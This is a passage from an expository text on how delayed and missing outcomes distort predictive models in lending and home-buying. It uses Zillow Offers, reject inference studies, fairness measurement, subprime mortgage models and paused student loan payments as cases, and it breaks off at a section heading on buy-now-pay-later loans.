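Delay did reduce accuracy in that simulation. Individual estimates were typically too high or too low by about 0.05, even though the errors nearly cancelled out on average. The delay was also short compared with the estimator's memory of about 100 cases. A delay of several hundred cases during rapid change could do much more damage.

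### Zillow Offers

Zillow Offers, a business run by the American property company Zillow, bought, renovated and resold homes. To make an offer, it had to predict what a home would sell for three to six months later. The outcome was the resale price, so the feedback latency was several months. Zillow's quarterly reports for 2021 show how quickly the business expanded in the meantime.

| Quarter of 2021 | Homes bought | Homes sold |
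|---|---|---|
| First | 1,856 | 1,965 |
| Second | 3,805 | 2,086 |
| Third | 9,680 | 3,032 |

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow wrote down the value of its unsold homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. It expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million, mainly on homes it was still due to buy in the fourth quarter. On 2 November it announced it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It said home prices had proved far harder to forecast than it had anticipated.

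Because resale results came late, Zillow was buying most heavily before it could see that its returns were falling. According to the company, homes sold in the second quarter returned nearly 6% before interest, and those were the latest full results it had when it made its summer offers. It expected to lose 5% to 7% on homes sold in the fourth quarter. In the third quarter it bought more than three homes for each one it sold, so it committed most of its money before it could check its new offers against resale prices.

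Zillow's forecasts went wrong as the rise in house prices slowed after an exceptional spring. If they had been right, the delay in seeing resale results would have cost nothing. Seeing those results immediately would not have prevented the forecasting error, but Zillow could have lowered its offers after the first few bad resales. To estimate what the delay cost, one would need to know when Zillow's offers became too high and how many contracts it signed between then and the first disappointing sales.

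The effect of growth is easier to estimate. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter, up from 3,805 in the second. If it overpaid by the same amount per home regardless of volume, about 60% of the third quarter's overpayment came from the expansion. This figure is rough because overpaying itself increases the number of purchases, since owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Shareholders who later sued the company alleged that it had deliberately raised offers above its model's prices to win more homes.

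Expansion also lengthened the delay. In October 2021, two weeks before it announced the closure, Zillow stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year because of a renovation backlog. A company can't sell a home that is waiting for repairs, so it learns the resale price later.

Zillow's larger rival Opendoor faced a similar wait for resale prices and bought more homes in the third quarter of 2021 (15,181), but it had no write-down on that scale. A long delay and rapid growth were therefore not enough to cause Zillow's loss, but they left any company in the business exposed to a forecasting error. A year later, after mortgage rates had risen and the housing market had weakened, Opendoor wrote down its homes by $573 million in a single quarter.

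## What can a lender learn about the applicants it refused?

Zillow eventually got a resale price for every home it sold, but a lender never observes whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. It has to infer this from how the people it approved behaved.

Three symbols describe the problem. X is what the lender records about an applicant, such as income and credit history. A is its decision, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Y is the outcome, 1 for default and 0 for repayment, and the lender sees Y only if A = 1. What it needs to know is P(Y = 1 | X), the default rate among all applicants with the features X. That rate is a weighted average of two others:

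P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X, A = 1) × P(A = 1 | X) + P(Y = 1 | X, A = 0) × P(A = 0 | X).

The lender's records contain everything on the right-hand side except P(Y = 1 | X, A = 0), the rate at which the refused applicants would have defaulted.

Suppose the lender approves 60% of the applicants with certain features, and 5% of those it approves default. The default rate for everyone with these features could be anywhere from 3% (0.6 × 5%), if all the refused applicants would have repaid, to 43% (3% + 40%), if all of them would have defaulted. More applications would not narrow this range, because 40% of the outcomes would still be missing. To narrow it, the lender needs either an assumption about the refused applicants or outcomes from some of them.

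### When approved applicants are a guide to refused ones

The usual assumption is that the labels are missing at random, which means that among applicants with the same recorded features, the lender's decision is unrelated to whether they would repay, or P(A = 1 | X, Y) = P(A = 1 | X). Despite the name, this doesn't require the lender to decide by chance. Under this assumption, the refused applicants in the example would also have defaulted at a rate of 5%.

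Labels are missing not at random if the decision still depends on the outcome Y among applicants with the same recorded features. Suppose a loan officer interviews a group of such applicants and refuses the 40% who seem unreliable, without recording why. If 5% of the approved applicants default and 15% of the refused ones would have, the true rate for the whole group is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% = 9%. A model trained on the approved applicants' records would predict 5%. If the lender then replaced the officer with the model and approved everyone in the group, it would get nearly twice as many defaults as it expected.

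*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes other ways this can happen. Staff may overrule the model because of a county court judgment (a British court order over an unpaid debt) that the model does not take into account, or privacy rules may force a lender to drop a feature that its old model used. A lender can rarely tell which condition holds, because it would need to examine factors that were not recorded.

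A strict cutoff limits what a lender can learn even if the labels are missing at random, because a lender that refuses everyone with certain features has no repayment data for such applicants. Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, give the example of a lender that refuses all unemployed applicants and so cannot estimate how unemployment affects repayment. The lender's model can only extrapolate from safer applicants, and the pattern among them may not hold for those it refused. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) similarly notes that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail in this situation, even when no unrecorded factor influenced the decisions.

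### Why false refusals stay hidden

Suppose a model estimates a group's default rate at 30% when the true rate is 12%, and the lender refuses everyone with an estimate above 20%. Each month 500 members of the group apply and the lender refuses them all, although 440 would repay. It therefore gets no repayment data from the group that could correct the estimate when the model is retrained. After five years, the lender has refused 26,400 people who would have repaid.

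If the two rates are swapped, so that the model predicts a 12% default rate and the true rate is 30%, the lender approves all 500 applicants in the first month. When their performance window closes, it has about 150 defaults instead of the expected 60, an excess of more than twelve standard deviations. The lender will have made many more of these loans by then, but it can hardly miss the error.

A lender can therefore see its false approvals but not its false refusals. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem as a graduate student advising a company that wanted to automate decisions on very small loans. He could check the new system's refusals against repayment records if loan officers had approved the applicants, but he had no such records for applicants the officers had refused and the system would have approved.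 He adds that a false approval loses the lender money, while a false refusal mostly harms the applicant.

Correcting only the visible errors also makes a lender too cautious over time. Suppose twenty groups of applicants all have a true default rate of 18%, and the lender initially estimates 14% for ten of them and 22% for the rest, so its estimates are right on average. It approves the groups it rated at 14%, sees their defaults and raises the estimate to 18%, but it refuses the groups it rated at 22% and never finds out that this estimate is too high. After one performance window, the average estimate has risen to 20%, and the only remaining errors are in the groups it refused.

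Even when lenders refuse most of a group, they usually approve at least a few members and learn whether those few repay. But the approved applicants usually have something else in their favour, such as a high income, so their repayments may be a poor guide to whether the others would have repaid.

*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) uses the term "censoring" for the extreme case in which every version of a model refuses applicants with certain features, so the lender never receives a label for any of them. Some of these refusals are correct because the applicant would have defaulted, but the lender cannot tell which. According to the paper, about 26 million people in the United States face a related problem because they need a credit history to get credit and need credit to build a history.

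The paper describes four ways in which censoring can begin:

- The original training data may be unrepresentative. In one simulation they left out part of a group that made up 15% of the population, and the model went on refusing the whole group through every round of retraining.
- The labels may be less accurate for one group. Suppose 70 out of 100 people in a group would repay, but the records wrongly show 28 of them as bad. The model finds only 42 good outcomes, and the lender refuses the group from then on.
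- The lender may raise its standards once, for instance in a recession. The next model learns only from people who met the higher standard, and so do the models after it.
- The applicants or the data about them may change. If home ownership becomes an optional question, some owners will leave it blank and look riskier than they are.

In the simulation, the usual measure of accuracy, the AUC, did not reveal the censored group. The AUC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen bad case as riskier than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A lender can calculate it only for people with labels, and no one in a censored group has one.

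Retraining can make such an error worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a small counterexample. Performative prediction is the study of models whose use changes the population they describe. Earlier work in the field showed that repeated retraining settles on a stable model under certain conditions, but it assumed that every label arrives.

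In the counterexample, 90% of applicants have the feature x = −1 and 10% have x = 1, and all of them would repay. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which ranges from 0 to some maximum B. It estimates the chance of repayment as 1 / (1 + e^(−θx)), and the lender approves anyone for whom θx is at least 0. If the lender has every applicant's label, the best-fitting θ is 0, and it approves everyone.

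Suppose instead that the lender starts with θ = 0.1 and B is 5. The model gives applicants with x = −1 a 47.5% chance of repaying, and the lender narrowly refuses them. It sees only the applicants with x = 1, all of whom repay, so the best-fitting value is θ = 5. The retrained model gives the refused applicants, who are 90% of the total, a 0.7% chance of repaying. One round of retraining has moved θ almost as far from the right value as it can go, although the population did not change.

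This model is artificially rigid, because raising its estimate for one kind of applicant automatically lowers its estimate for the other. A more flexible model might not fail this way. The counterexample shows that retraining on approved applicants is not guaranteed to work, but not how often it fails in practice.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose setting a lower and an upper limit on each refused applicant's chance of repaying, then training the model to do as well as possible in the worst case within those limits. The resulting model stays within a calculable distance of the one a lender would get if it knew every applicant's repayment outcome. In their lending simulation, it performed almost as well as that model. But if the lender knows nothing about an applicant, the limits are 0% and 100%, and that guarantee is weak.

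### Comparing lenient and strict loan officers

Where people make the decisions, differences between them can supply some of the missing outcomes. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) developed a method for this, called contraction, in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their main example is bail, where a judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether they would fail to appear.

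Suppose a bank assigns 1,000 applications at random to each of two loan officers. The lenient officer approves 900, of whom 90 default. The strict officer approves 700, of whom 56 default. To test a model at the strict officer's approval rate, an analyst takes the lenient officer's 900 loans and removes the 200 that the model rates as riskiest. If 50 of those 200 defaulted, the remaining 700 loans include 40 defaults, 16 fewer than the strict officer had. The analyst uses only observed outcomes, so the comparison holds even if the officers relied on impressions they never recorded.

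The method works only if the assignment is random, or close to it, because a lenient officer who works in a prosperous district would make the model look better than it is. The officers must also differ in strictness, and the lenient one must have a large enough caseload. Even then, the analyst can't test the model at an approval rate above 90%. The result also includes the lenient officer's 100 refusals, some of which a model working alone might have approved. A lender that has replaced its officers with a single model and a fixed cutoff can't use the method, because it no longer has differences in strictness to compare.

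In more recent work, D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues on how much remains unknown when a lender compares an untried system with its current loan officers. The uncertainty comes from the applicants whom the officers refused but the system would approve. If these are 6% of all applicants and both kinds of error count equally, they would add 6 points to the system's error rate if they all defaulted, or 6 points to the officers' error rate if they all repaid.

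Combining the records of lenient and strict officers can reduce this uncertainty. Suppose applications go to officers at random, and the system would approve 80% of all applicants.

| Of all applicants handled | Lenient officers | Strict officers |
|---|---|---|
| System would approve; officers approved; repaid | 64% | 66% |
| System would approve; officers approved; defaulted | 10% | 3% |
| System would approve; officers refused | 6% | 11% |

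The two sets of applicants differ only by chance, so the system would approve at least 66% who repay and at least 10% who default. That leaves 4% unknown, compared with 6% if the analyst used only the lenient officers. As D'Amour notes, this improves on the earlier approach, which compared a system with the most lenient decision maker alone.

### Guessing the missing labels

Reject inference means using refused applicants to improve a model, usually by guessing how they would have repaid. The crudest method is to label all of them as bad. The lender can also label them by their credit-bureau scores, or score them with its existing model and label everyone above a cutoff as bad.

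Parceling is a more cautious version. The lender sorts refused applicants into bands by score and labels only a share of each band as bad. It can set that share higher than the default rate of approved applicants in the same band, to allow for whatever led it to refuse the others. If 10% of approved applicants in a band default, the lender might label 15% of the refused ones as bad. Parceling can therefore work when labels are missing not at random, but only if the lender chooses the adjustment well.

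Reweighting leaves the refused applicants unlabelled and gives more weight to approved applicants who had a low chance of approval, just as a payment network can give more weight to fraud reports from a slow bank. It assumes that the labels are missing at random, and it requires the lender's decisions to be somewhat unpredictable. If a fixed rule determines every decision, every approved applicant had a 100% chance of approval, so the weights are all equal and reweighting has no effect.

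Selection models, which build on work by the economist James Heckman, estimate one equation for approval and another for default, and allow unrecorded factors to affect both. They can correct for labels that are missing not at random, but they typically assume the unrecorded factors follow a normal distribution.

None of these methods adds a new outcome. In the earlier example, the existing model estimates a group's default rate at 30%. Labels based on its scores would carry that estimate into the next training set, where it would look like evidence.

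### Two lenders that approved people they would normally refuse

To test whether reject inference works, researchers need to know how refused applicants would have repaid. Banasik and Crook had data from a British lender that sometimes approved almost everyone, at its own expense, so that it could build models without this gap in repayment data. The data covered 12,208 applicants and showed which of them the lender would normally have refused.

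Reject inference had no room to improve the model at the lender's real cutoff. The lender normally approved about two thirds of applicants, and nearly 30% of those turned out to be bad payers. That was enough bad payers for a model built only on approved applicants to predict the behaviour of all applicants as well as a model built on everyone.

Banasik and Crook therefore created stricter cutoffs. They built an approval rule from the 2,540 Scottish applicants and used it to rank the 9,668 English and Welsh applicants in five bands. The share who repaid was 89% in the safest band and 45% in the riskiest. They then trained a model on the safest band alone, as if the lender had refused the other four fifths.

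This model classified 89.3% of cases correctly when tested on other applicants from the safest band, but a lender that predicted repayment for everyone in the band would have been right 89% of the time. On all applicants, the model was right in 70.2% of cases, while a model trained on everyone reached 73.7%. Missing labels therefore reduced the model's accuracy by about 3.5 points and made the test result about 19 points too high.

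Reject inference recovered almost none of the 3.5 points. Reweighting reduced the share of correct classifications to 69.2%. A selection model reached 69.8%, slightly below the 70.1% of the equivalent model without the correction. The two methods together reached 56.8%, which is worse than predicting that everyone would repay. The weights were part of the problem, because only 167 approved applicants resembled people the rule would refuse, and they had to represent 5,157 others. They had also repaid about as well as many of the safer applicants, so giving them more weight added little information about bad payers.

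Simply knowing what share of all applicants would repay would have helped the lender more. It could have moved the model's cutoff to match that share, which would have raised accuracy from 70.2% to 72.6%, about two thirds of the possible gain, without knowing which refused applicants would have repaid. A lender could estimate the share from a modest number of loans approved at random.

Monedo, an online lender, made loans of this kind. Kozodoi and colleagues studied the small consumer loans it made in Spain between 2013 and 2019, using data on 39,579 approved applications, 18,047 refused ones and 1,967 that the company had approved without scoring them. Borrowers fell behind for at least three months in a row on 39% of the loans approved in the normal way and 66% of those approved without scoring.

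Monedo had historically approved 20% to 40% of applicants. If the loans made without scoring represent all applicants, these figures imply that roughly 73% to 84% of the people it refused would have defaulted and the rest would have repaid. Most refusals were therefore right, but the sample alone doesn't show which refused applicants would have repaid.

Tests on approved applicants again made the model look better than it was. They overstated its AUC by about 0.12, so a true AUC of 0.80 would have appeared to be roughly 0.92. The distortion was larger in a separate simulation, where tests on approved applicants put the share of bad loans at 1.4%, when the true share among new approvals was 21%.

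Kozodoi and colleagues reduced the error by including refused applicants in the test. Their method, Bayesian evaluation, repeatedly gives each refused applicant a random label weighted by an existing score. An applicant whose score implies a 70% risk gets the label "bad" in about 70% of repetitions. The analyst calculates the model's accuracy in each repetition and takes the average. On Monedo's data, this reduced the error in the AUC from 0.12 to 0.01.

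The method works because a rough guess about the refused applicants is better than leaving them out. But Bayesian evaluation depends on the old scores, so a lender can't use it to discover that those scores are badly wrong about one group. If the old score implies a bad rate of 30% for a group and the true rate is 12%, the method will label about 30% of the group as bad and overstate how justified the refusals were.

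The effect on training was smaller. Kozodoi and colleagues trained models in several ways and tested each on the loans approved without scoring. The last column below shows the share of loans that would have been bad if a lender had approved the 20% to 40% of applicants the model rated safest.

| Treatment of refused applicants in training | AUC | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.798 | 23.9% |
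| Label them all bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label them by credit-bureau score | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Label them with a cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Selection model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Bias-aware self-learning, the researchers' own method, sets aside the refused applicants who differ most from approved ones, because guesses about them are unreliable, and those who differ least, because they add little. A simple model then labels only the cases where its predictions are most confident, and a more powerful model learns from the enlarged data. In simulations, the best results came from labelling fewer than a tenth of the refused applicants. Labelling all of them made the training data more representative, but wrong labels often cancelled the benefit.

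The best method prevented only about 18 bad loans per 1,000 approved. In the simulations, it recovered about a quarter of the accuracy lost to missing labels, and it helped mainly when the lender approved fewer than 20% of applicants. That fits Banasik and Crook's finding that a lender approving two thirds of applicants had nothing to gain.

Better evaluation increased profit more than reject inference did. Kozodoi and colleagues calculated the profit of a hypothetical lender that chooses what share of applicants to approve, using loan sizes and interest rates typical of small American loans. If the lender recovered half of each defaulted loan, reject inference added $2.97 per loan and Bayesian evaluation added $29.27. A lender that relies on tests of approved applicants underestimates its future defaults and so approves too many people.

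The 2024 preprint describes the $29.27 as a profit improvement of about 8%. It is about 8% of the average loan of $375, which is different from an 8% rise in profit. A gain of about 8 cents per dollar lent is also hard to reconcile with the preprint's stated maximum of 5.67 cents. The abstract of the version published in 2025 gives a gain of up to 5.76 cents and omits the 8%. The ranking of the two methods is more reliable than either amount, because the calculation did not use Monedo's actual profits. Three of the five researchers worked for the company at the time, and its borrowers defaulted far more often than those of an ordinary bank.

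### Measuring fairness between groups

A lender checking whether it treats two groups equally also lacks repayment outcomes for the applicants it refused. One common standard, equality of opportunity, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups. Suppose 800 applicants in each group would repay, and the lender approves 600 of them in one group and 300 in the other. Their approval rates are 75% and 37.5%. But an auditor who looks only at approved applicants would calculate a rate of 100% for both groups, because everyone in that data who repaid had been approved.

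Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that this measure is always equal across groups of approved applicants. They also find that equality in repayment rates or decision accuracy among approved applicants does not guarantee equality among all applicants. A lender that adjusted its model until the groups looked equal among approved applicants could hide a disparity without reducing it.

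Filling in the missing labels with predictions can create a different distortion. If r is the share of a group that the lender refuses, and ε is the average error of the predictions for those people, then the estimated gap between two groups' repayment rates is

estimated gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀).

Suppose 80% of each group would repay, and the lender's predicted repayment rate for refused applicants is 10 points too low in both groups. If the lender refuses 20% of the first group and 60% of the second, its estimated repayment rates for the whole groups are 78% and 74%. The prediction error is the same in both groups, but the second group's estimate is 4 points lower because the lender has to predict the outcomes of a larger share of its applicants.

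The formula also limits how large the true gap can be. If the estimated gap is at most 2 points and the distortion r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀ is at most 2 points in either direction, the true gap can't exceed 4 points. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate the prediction error by reweighting people whom earlier versions of the lender's policy approved. In partly simulated settings, an algorithm using this approach was about as fair as one with access to every label. But the approach assumes that labels are missing at random and that earlier policies approved some people similar to those the lender now refuses.

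*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, a preliminary draft by Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), examines what a lender or regulator can conclude without assuming anything about how the labels went missing. They measure fairness by approval rates, which can be calculated without knowing outcomes, and accuracy by the share of wrong decisions. In some cases the available labels are enough to prove that a better system exists, and the researchers can then construct one that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

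Incomplete labels can be enough to show whether approving or refusing a group would produce fewer wrong decisions. Suppose a lender approved 90% of applicants with certain features and 70% of those approved defaulted. Even if every refused applicant would have repaid, 63% of the whole group would have defaulted, so refusing them all would produce fewer wrong decisions than approving them all. If the lender had refused everyone with those features, the default rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

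Liu, Molinari and Velez obtain exact answers for any measure of accuracy or fairness if labels are missing at random and every kind of applicant has some chance of producing a label. A lender with a fixed cutoff fails the second condition because it never approves anyone beyond the cutoff.

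## What happens when loan defaults surface late or stay off the record?

A lender knows that it has no repayment records for the people it refused. Gaps in its records of approved loans can be harder to notice. A loan marked "good" may default after the lender has stopped checking, and a borrower's missed payments may never appear in the credit file.

### Choosing the performance window

A lender that labels every loan good or bad at a fixed age has to choose that age. The table below uses an invented default curve for 1,000 five-year loans, 100 of which eventually default. The last column applies to a lender that trains its model on 1 January 2026, using only loans old enough to have a label.

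| Performance window | Defaults recorded | Defaults missed | Newest usable loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8 | 92 | June 2025 |
| 12 months | 25 | 75 | December 2024 |
| 24 months | 60 | 40 | December 2023 |
| 36 months | 80 | 20 | December 2022 |
| 60 months | 100 | 0 | December 2020 |

With a 12-month window, 75 future defaulters enter the training data as good borrowers. The lender can correct for them by multiplying its 12-month default rate by four, but as with counts of early defaults, this works only if all its loans follow the same curve. Suppose the lender also offers a loan with interest-only payments for the first two years. This loan also produces 100 defaults per 1,000 loans, but only 30 occur in the first 24 months, while payments are low. A model with a 24-month window would rate it half as risky as the ordinary loan.

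The FICO score, the best-known American credit score, ranks people by their chance of having trouble repaying debt within two years, though a mortgage can last thirty. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, cite a 1993 study in which the score's ability to predict mortgage defaults fell by about 25% when the window was extended to three to five years.

A longer window means older training data, and how much that matters depends on the economy. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, trained a separate model on the American mortgages issued in each year from 2004 to 2016, then tested each model on every other year. They counted defaults within 24 months. The model trained on home-purchase loans from 2012 came within 20% of the actual number of defaults for every later year up to 2016, but the model trained on loans from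 2006 predicted 37% too few defaults for 2007.

Four-year-old data in a calm period therefore worked better than one-year-old data in a crisis, which no lender could have had in time anyway.

### Subprime mortgages and the sale of loans

Subprime mortgages are home loans to people with weak credit records. American lenders sold many of these loans through securitisation, in which investors buy shares in a pool of loans, receive the repayments and bear the losses. The share of new subprime mortgages sold this way rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. Investors could typically return a loan only if it defaulted within three months. After that, the lender lost nothing if the borrower stopped paying. On the invented curve above, at most 8 of the 100 defaults would occur that early.

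Rajan and colleagues argue that selling loans changed what information lenders collected about borrowers. Suppose two applicants have the same credit score and the same deposit, but a loan officer who makes a few calls learns that one of them is about to lose her job. A lender that keeps its loans would refuse her, but one that sells them can't prove to investors what the officer heard. It gets the same price for both loans, so it has no reason to pay for the calls and approves both applicants. More of its borrowers then default even though their recorded data look the same as before, which is a form of concept drift caused by the lender's own behaviour.

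Rajan and colleagues studied about 2.9 million securitised subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006. Credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the home's value explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, which suggests that lenders had come to rely on little else. In the published version of the study, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) describe lenders as basing rates only on the variables they reported to investors.

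The researchers then fitted a default model to the loans from 1997 to 2000, when securitisation was less common, and used it to predict defaults within two years on later loans.

| Year of issue | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Shortfall as a share of actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 25% |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 33% |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 42% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 56% |
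| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 70% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 77% |

The default rate fell between 2001 and 2003, but by less than the model predicted. Borrowers' average credit score rose from 611 to 637 over the same period, yet these borrowers defaulted more often than earlier borrowers with similar scores. Anyone who watched only the default rate would have thought that lending was becoming safer.

Delay does not fully explain why this went uncorrected. The two-year outcomes of the 2001 loans were complete by the end of 2003. An analyst could have found the first shortfall then, although it would have been easy to blame the 2001 recession. Lenders issued about two thirds of the loans in the data after that. The rating agency Standard & Poor's did not adjust its own default model until November 2007, when it raised predicted defaults on loans without proof of income or assets by about 60%.

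Retraining would have reduced the errors but not eliminated them. With a model fitted to all loans up to the previous year, the shortfall for 2006 loans was 15.1 percentage points, down from 25.5. A lender could not have achieved this much improvement at the time, because the model used outcomes that were not complete until the end of 2007.

Two further tests support the explanation based on loan sales. A loan officer's private knowledge should matter most when there is little paperwork, and in 2006 the retrained models did fall short by more on poorly documented loans (20.1 points) than on fully documented ones (9.8 points). On poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitisation took off, the average error was about 1 point and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

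The evidence is still indirect. Lenders had sold every loan in the data, and the researchers did not know what share of its loans each lender sold. They compared years, so anything else that changed steadily over that period could also have contributed to the errors.

### Why the record looked good while house prices rose

Suppose a borrower owes $190,000 on a home that cost $200,000, and she loses her job. If the home is now worth $220,000, she can sell it or refinance, replacing the old loan with a new one. Either way, the original lender gets its money and records a good loan. If the home is worth only $180,000, a sale would not cover the debt, and she is likely to default. The recorded outcome therefore depends on both the borrower and the housing market, and a model trained on outcomes from a period of rising prices estimates how often people default when they can sell or refinance.

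More than 70% of the loans that Rajan and colleagues studied carried a penalty for early repayment. The penalty could make repaying early an expensive way to avoid default, which may help explain why so many borrowers defaulted even before house prices fell.

Kiefer and Mayock's figures for home-purchase mortgages cover a much broader range of borrowers, so the default rates are lower. The figures show how quickly the record went out of date.

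| Year of issue | House prices over the next two years | Defaults within two years | Outcomes complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | +21.1% | 3.5% | End of 2006 |
| 2005 | +7.5% | 5.1% | End of 2007 |
| 2006 | −5.4% | 8.6% | End of 2008 |
| 2007 | −12.0% | 11.8% | End of 2009 |

In January 2007, a lender that labeled loans by whether they defaulted within 24 months had complete labels only for loans issued up to the end of 2004. Borrowers in 2004 had a default rate of 3.5%. Loans issued in 2007 went on to default at more than three times that rate.

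Rajan and colleagues gave their retrained model the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after a loan, to see how much of the error came from prices. The shortfall dropped from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 points for 2006 loans, but barely changed for loans from 2001 to 2004. Kiefer and Mayock gave their models the later path of unemployment and mortgage rates as well as house prices. The model trained on 2006 purchase loans then predicted 12% too few defaults for 2007, instead of 37% too few. Falling prices and a weakening economy therefore account for much of the failure on the last loans before the crisis, but they don't explain the earlier errors.

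### Other explanations of the crisis

Analysts may have understood the danger but underestimated its probability. Rajan and colleagues cite research by Gerardi and others, who found that analysts could have predicted how strongly foreclosures would respond to a fall in house prices, but thought such a fall unlikely. Faster reporting of defaults would have done little to correct that judgement, because a borrower's missed payments are a poor guide to future house prices.

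Lenders may also have gambled deliberately. In a preliminary paper, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2010) examined New Century, a large subprime lender that went bankrupt in 2007. In 2004 it suddenly began issuing large numbers of interest-only loans, whose returns depended more heavily on house prices than those of standard loans, adding to the house-price risk it already carried. The researchers consider this consistent with a distressed firm taking bigger risks because its creditors would bear much of the loss if the bet failed. If so, New Century still cared how its loans turned out, and better feedback might not have made it more cautious.

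Kiefer and Mayock raise a different objection to the explanation based on loan sales. Default models can fail without private securitisation, since theirs also failed after 2008, when it had almost disappeared. A model trained on 2009 purchase loans predicted 42% too many defaults for 2015, even when given the actual path of the economy.

It could still have caused much of the earlier failure, when the errors were in the opposite direction. Lenders also did not go back to keeping all their loans. In the first nine months of 2019, about 61% of new mortgages by value still went to the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac or into securities guaranteed by the federal agency Ginnie Mae.

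The two studies also disagree about the remedy. Kiefer and Mayock found that training on a mix of good and bad years generally made standard statistical models more stable but did little for a machine-learning method they tested. Rajan and colleagues warn that a longer history can make predictions worse by combining loans made under different incentives. Both can be right, because data from an old recession can help a lender prepare for the next one, but if lenders have changed how they choose borrowers, old loans are a poor guide to new ones with the same recorded features.

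### Student loans that stayed current on paper

Government policy can also keep missed payments out of the record. The United States paused payments on federal student loans for 43 months, from 2020 until September 2023. Borrowers had no payments due, so their credit files correctly showed that they were up to date, but that status was not evidence that they could afford to pay.

The pause also marked past-due loans as current. According to the New York Fed's *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025), the median credit score of borrowers who were behind but not in default in 2019 rose from 501 to 575 within a year. In late 2022, the Fresh Start program marked defaulted loans as current too. The median score of borrowers who had been in default in 2019 rose from 564 in early 2022 to 608 a year later.

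When payments resumed in October 2023, loan servicers did not report missed payments to the credit bureaus for another year. The Education Department had records of them, but a bank that relied on credit files could not see them. The New York Fed combined the department's records with credit files to estimate the unreported arrears. By the end of September 2024, borrowers were more than 30 days behind on 15.6% of student debt, or over $250 billion owed by 9.7 million people. The credit files showed less than 1% as seriously overdue, but that figure uses a 90-day threshold, so the gap overstates what was missing. Even the department's records were incomplete, because the department reset loans to current once they were 90 days late.

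In the first quarter of 2025, the share of student debt that credit files showed as at least 90 days overdue jumped to nearly 8%. The New York Fed's *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025) also reports that 13.7% of borrowers were seriously behind or in default, slightly fewer than the 14.4% in early 2020, so the files had caught up with a problem about as large as it was then.

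| Credit score at the end of 2024 | Newly delinquent borrowers | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | 3.2 million | −74 |
| 620 to 719 | 2.0 million | −140 |
| 720 and above | 0.4 million | −177 |

Many of the 2.4 million borrowers in the upper two groups could have qualified for a new car loan, credit card or mortgage just before their scores fell. But the size of the fall shows only how strongly the scoring formula reacts to a missed student loan payment. To learn how much the old scores understated the risk, a lender would have to compare these borrowers' later defaults on other debts with those of people with the same scores but no hidden arrears.

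A federal student loan goes into default after 270 days of missed payments, so the first new defaults reached credit files only in the last quarter of 2025, two years after payments resumed. The New York Fed's *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026) reports new defaults by about 3.6 million borrowers in two quarters. Their average credit score fell from 567 in the third quarter of 2024 to 476 at the end of 2025.

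More than three quarters of the borrowers who defaulted had been up to date in 2019 or had no payment due, so old records would not have identified most of them. More defaults may follow, because most of the roughly 7 million borrowers on a repayment plan that has since ended had not resumed payments by early 2026.

### Ranking borrowers and predicting how many will default

A model can rank borrowers correctly by risk and still mispredict how many will default. Suppose it predicts default rates of 2% and 4% for two groups, and the actual rates are 6% and 12%. A lender could still use the model to choose the safer group, but would charge far too little interest if it set rates from these predictions. Kiefer and Mayock make this distinction and test only the predicted number of defaults, so the failures they report don't show that their models ranked borrowers badly.

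The return of student loan arrears provides some evidence that credit scores still ranked borrowers well. Of the people newly recorded as delinquent in early 2025, 56.6% already had scores below 620, compared with 28.3% of all student loan borrowers in 2024. Borrowers with low scores were roughly three times as likely as other borrowers to appear as newly delinquent, even though the pause had raised many of those scores. The comparison is rough because the 2024 group includes people who had no payments due and could not fall behind. Many of the delinquent borrowers had stopped paying before the end of 2024, and trouble with other debts may already have lowered their scores, so the figures don't show how early scores could have been used to predict the missed payments.

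The evidence from subprime mortgages is mixed. Rajan and colleagues found that the model underestimated defaults most among borrowers with low credit scores. These borrowers still defaulted more often than those with high scores, and the gap was even wider than the model predicted. But the model became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. A measure of how well its predictions explained actual defaults fell from 7% on the loans used to build the model to about 3% for 2001 loans and 1% for 2006 loans. Some decline is normal when a model is applied to new data, but the further drop after 2001 suggests that its ranking of borrowers by risk also deteriorated.

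The student loan pause is therefore strong evidence that policy can hide missed payments from lenders, but much weaker evidence that credit scores stopped working. In the mortgage case, lenders and investors could eventually see the defaults, which showed that the model's predictions had been far too low.

### Buy-now-pay-later loans
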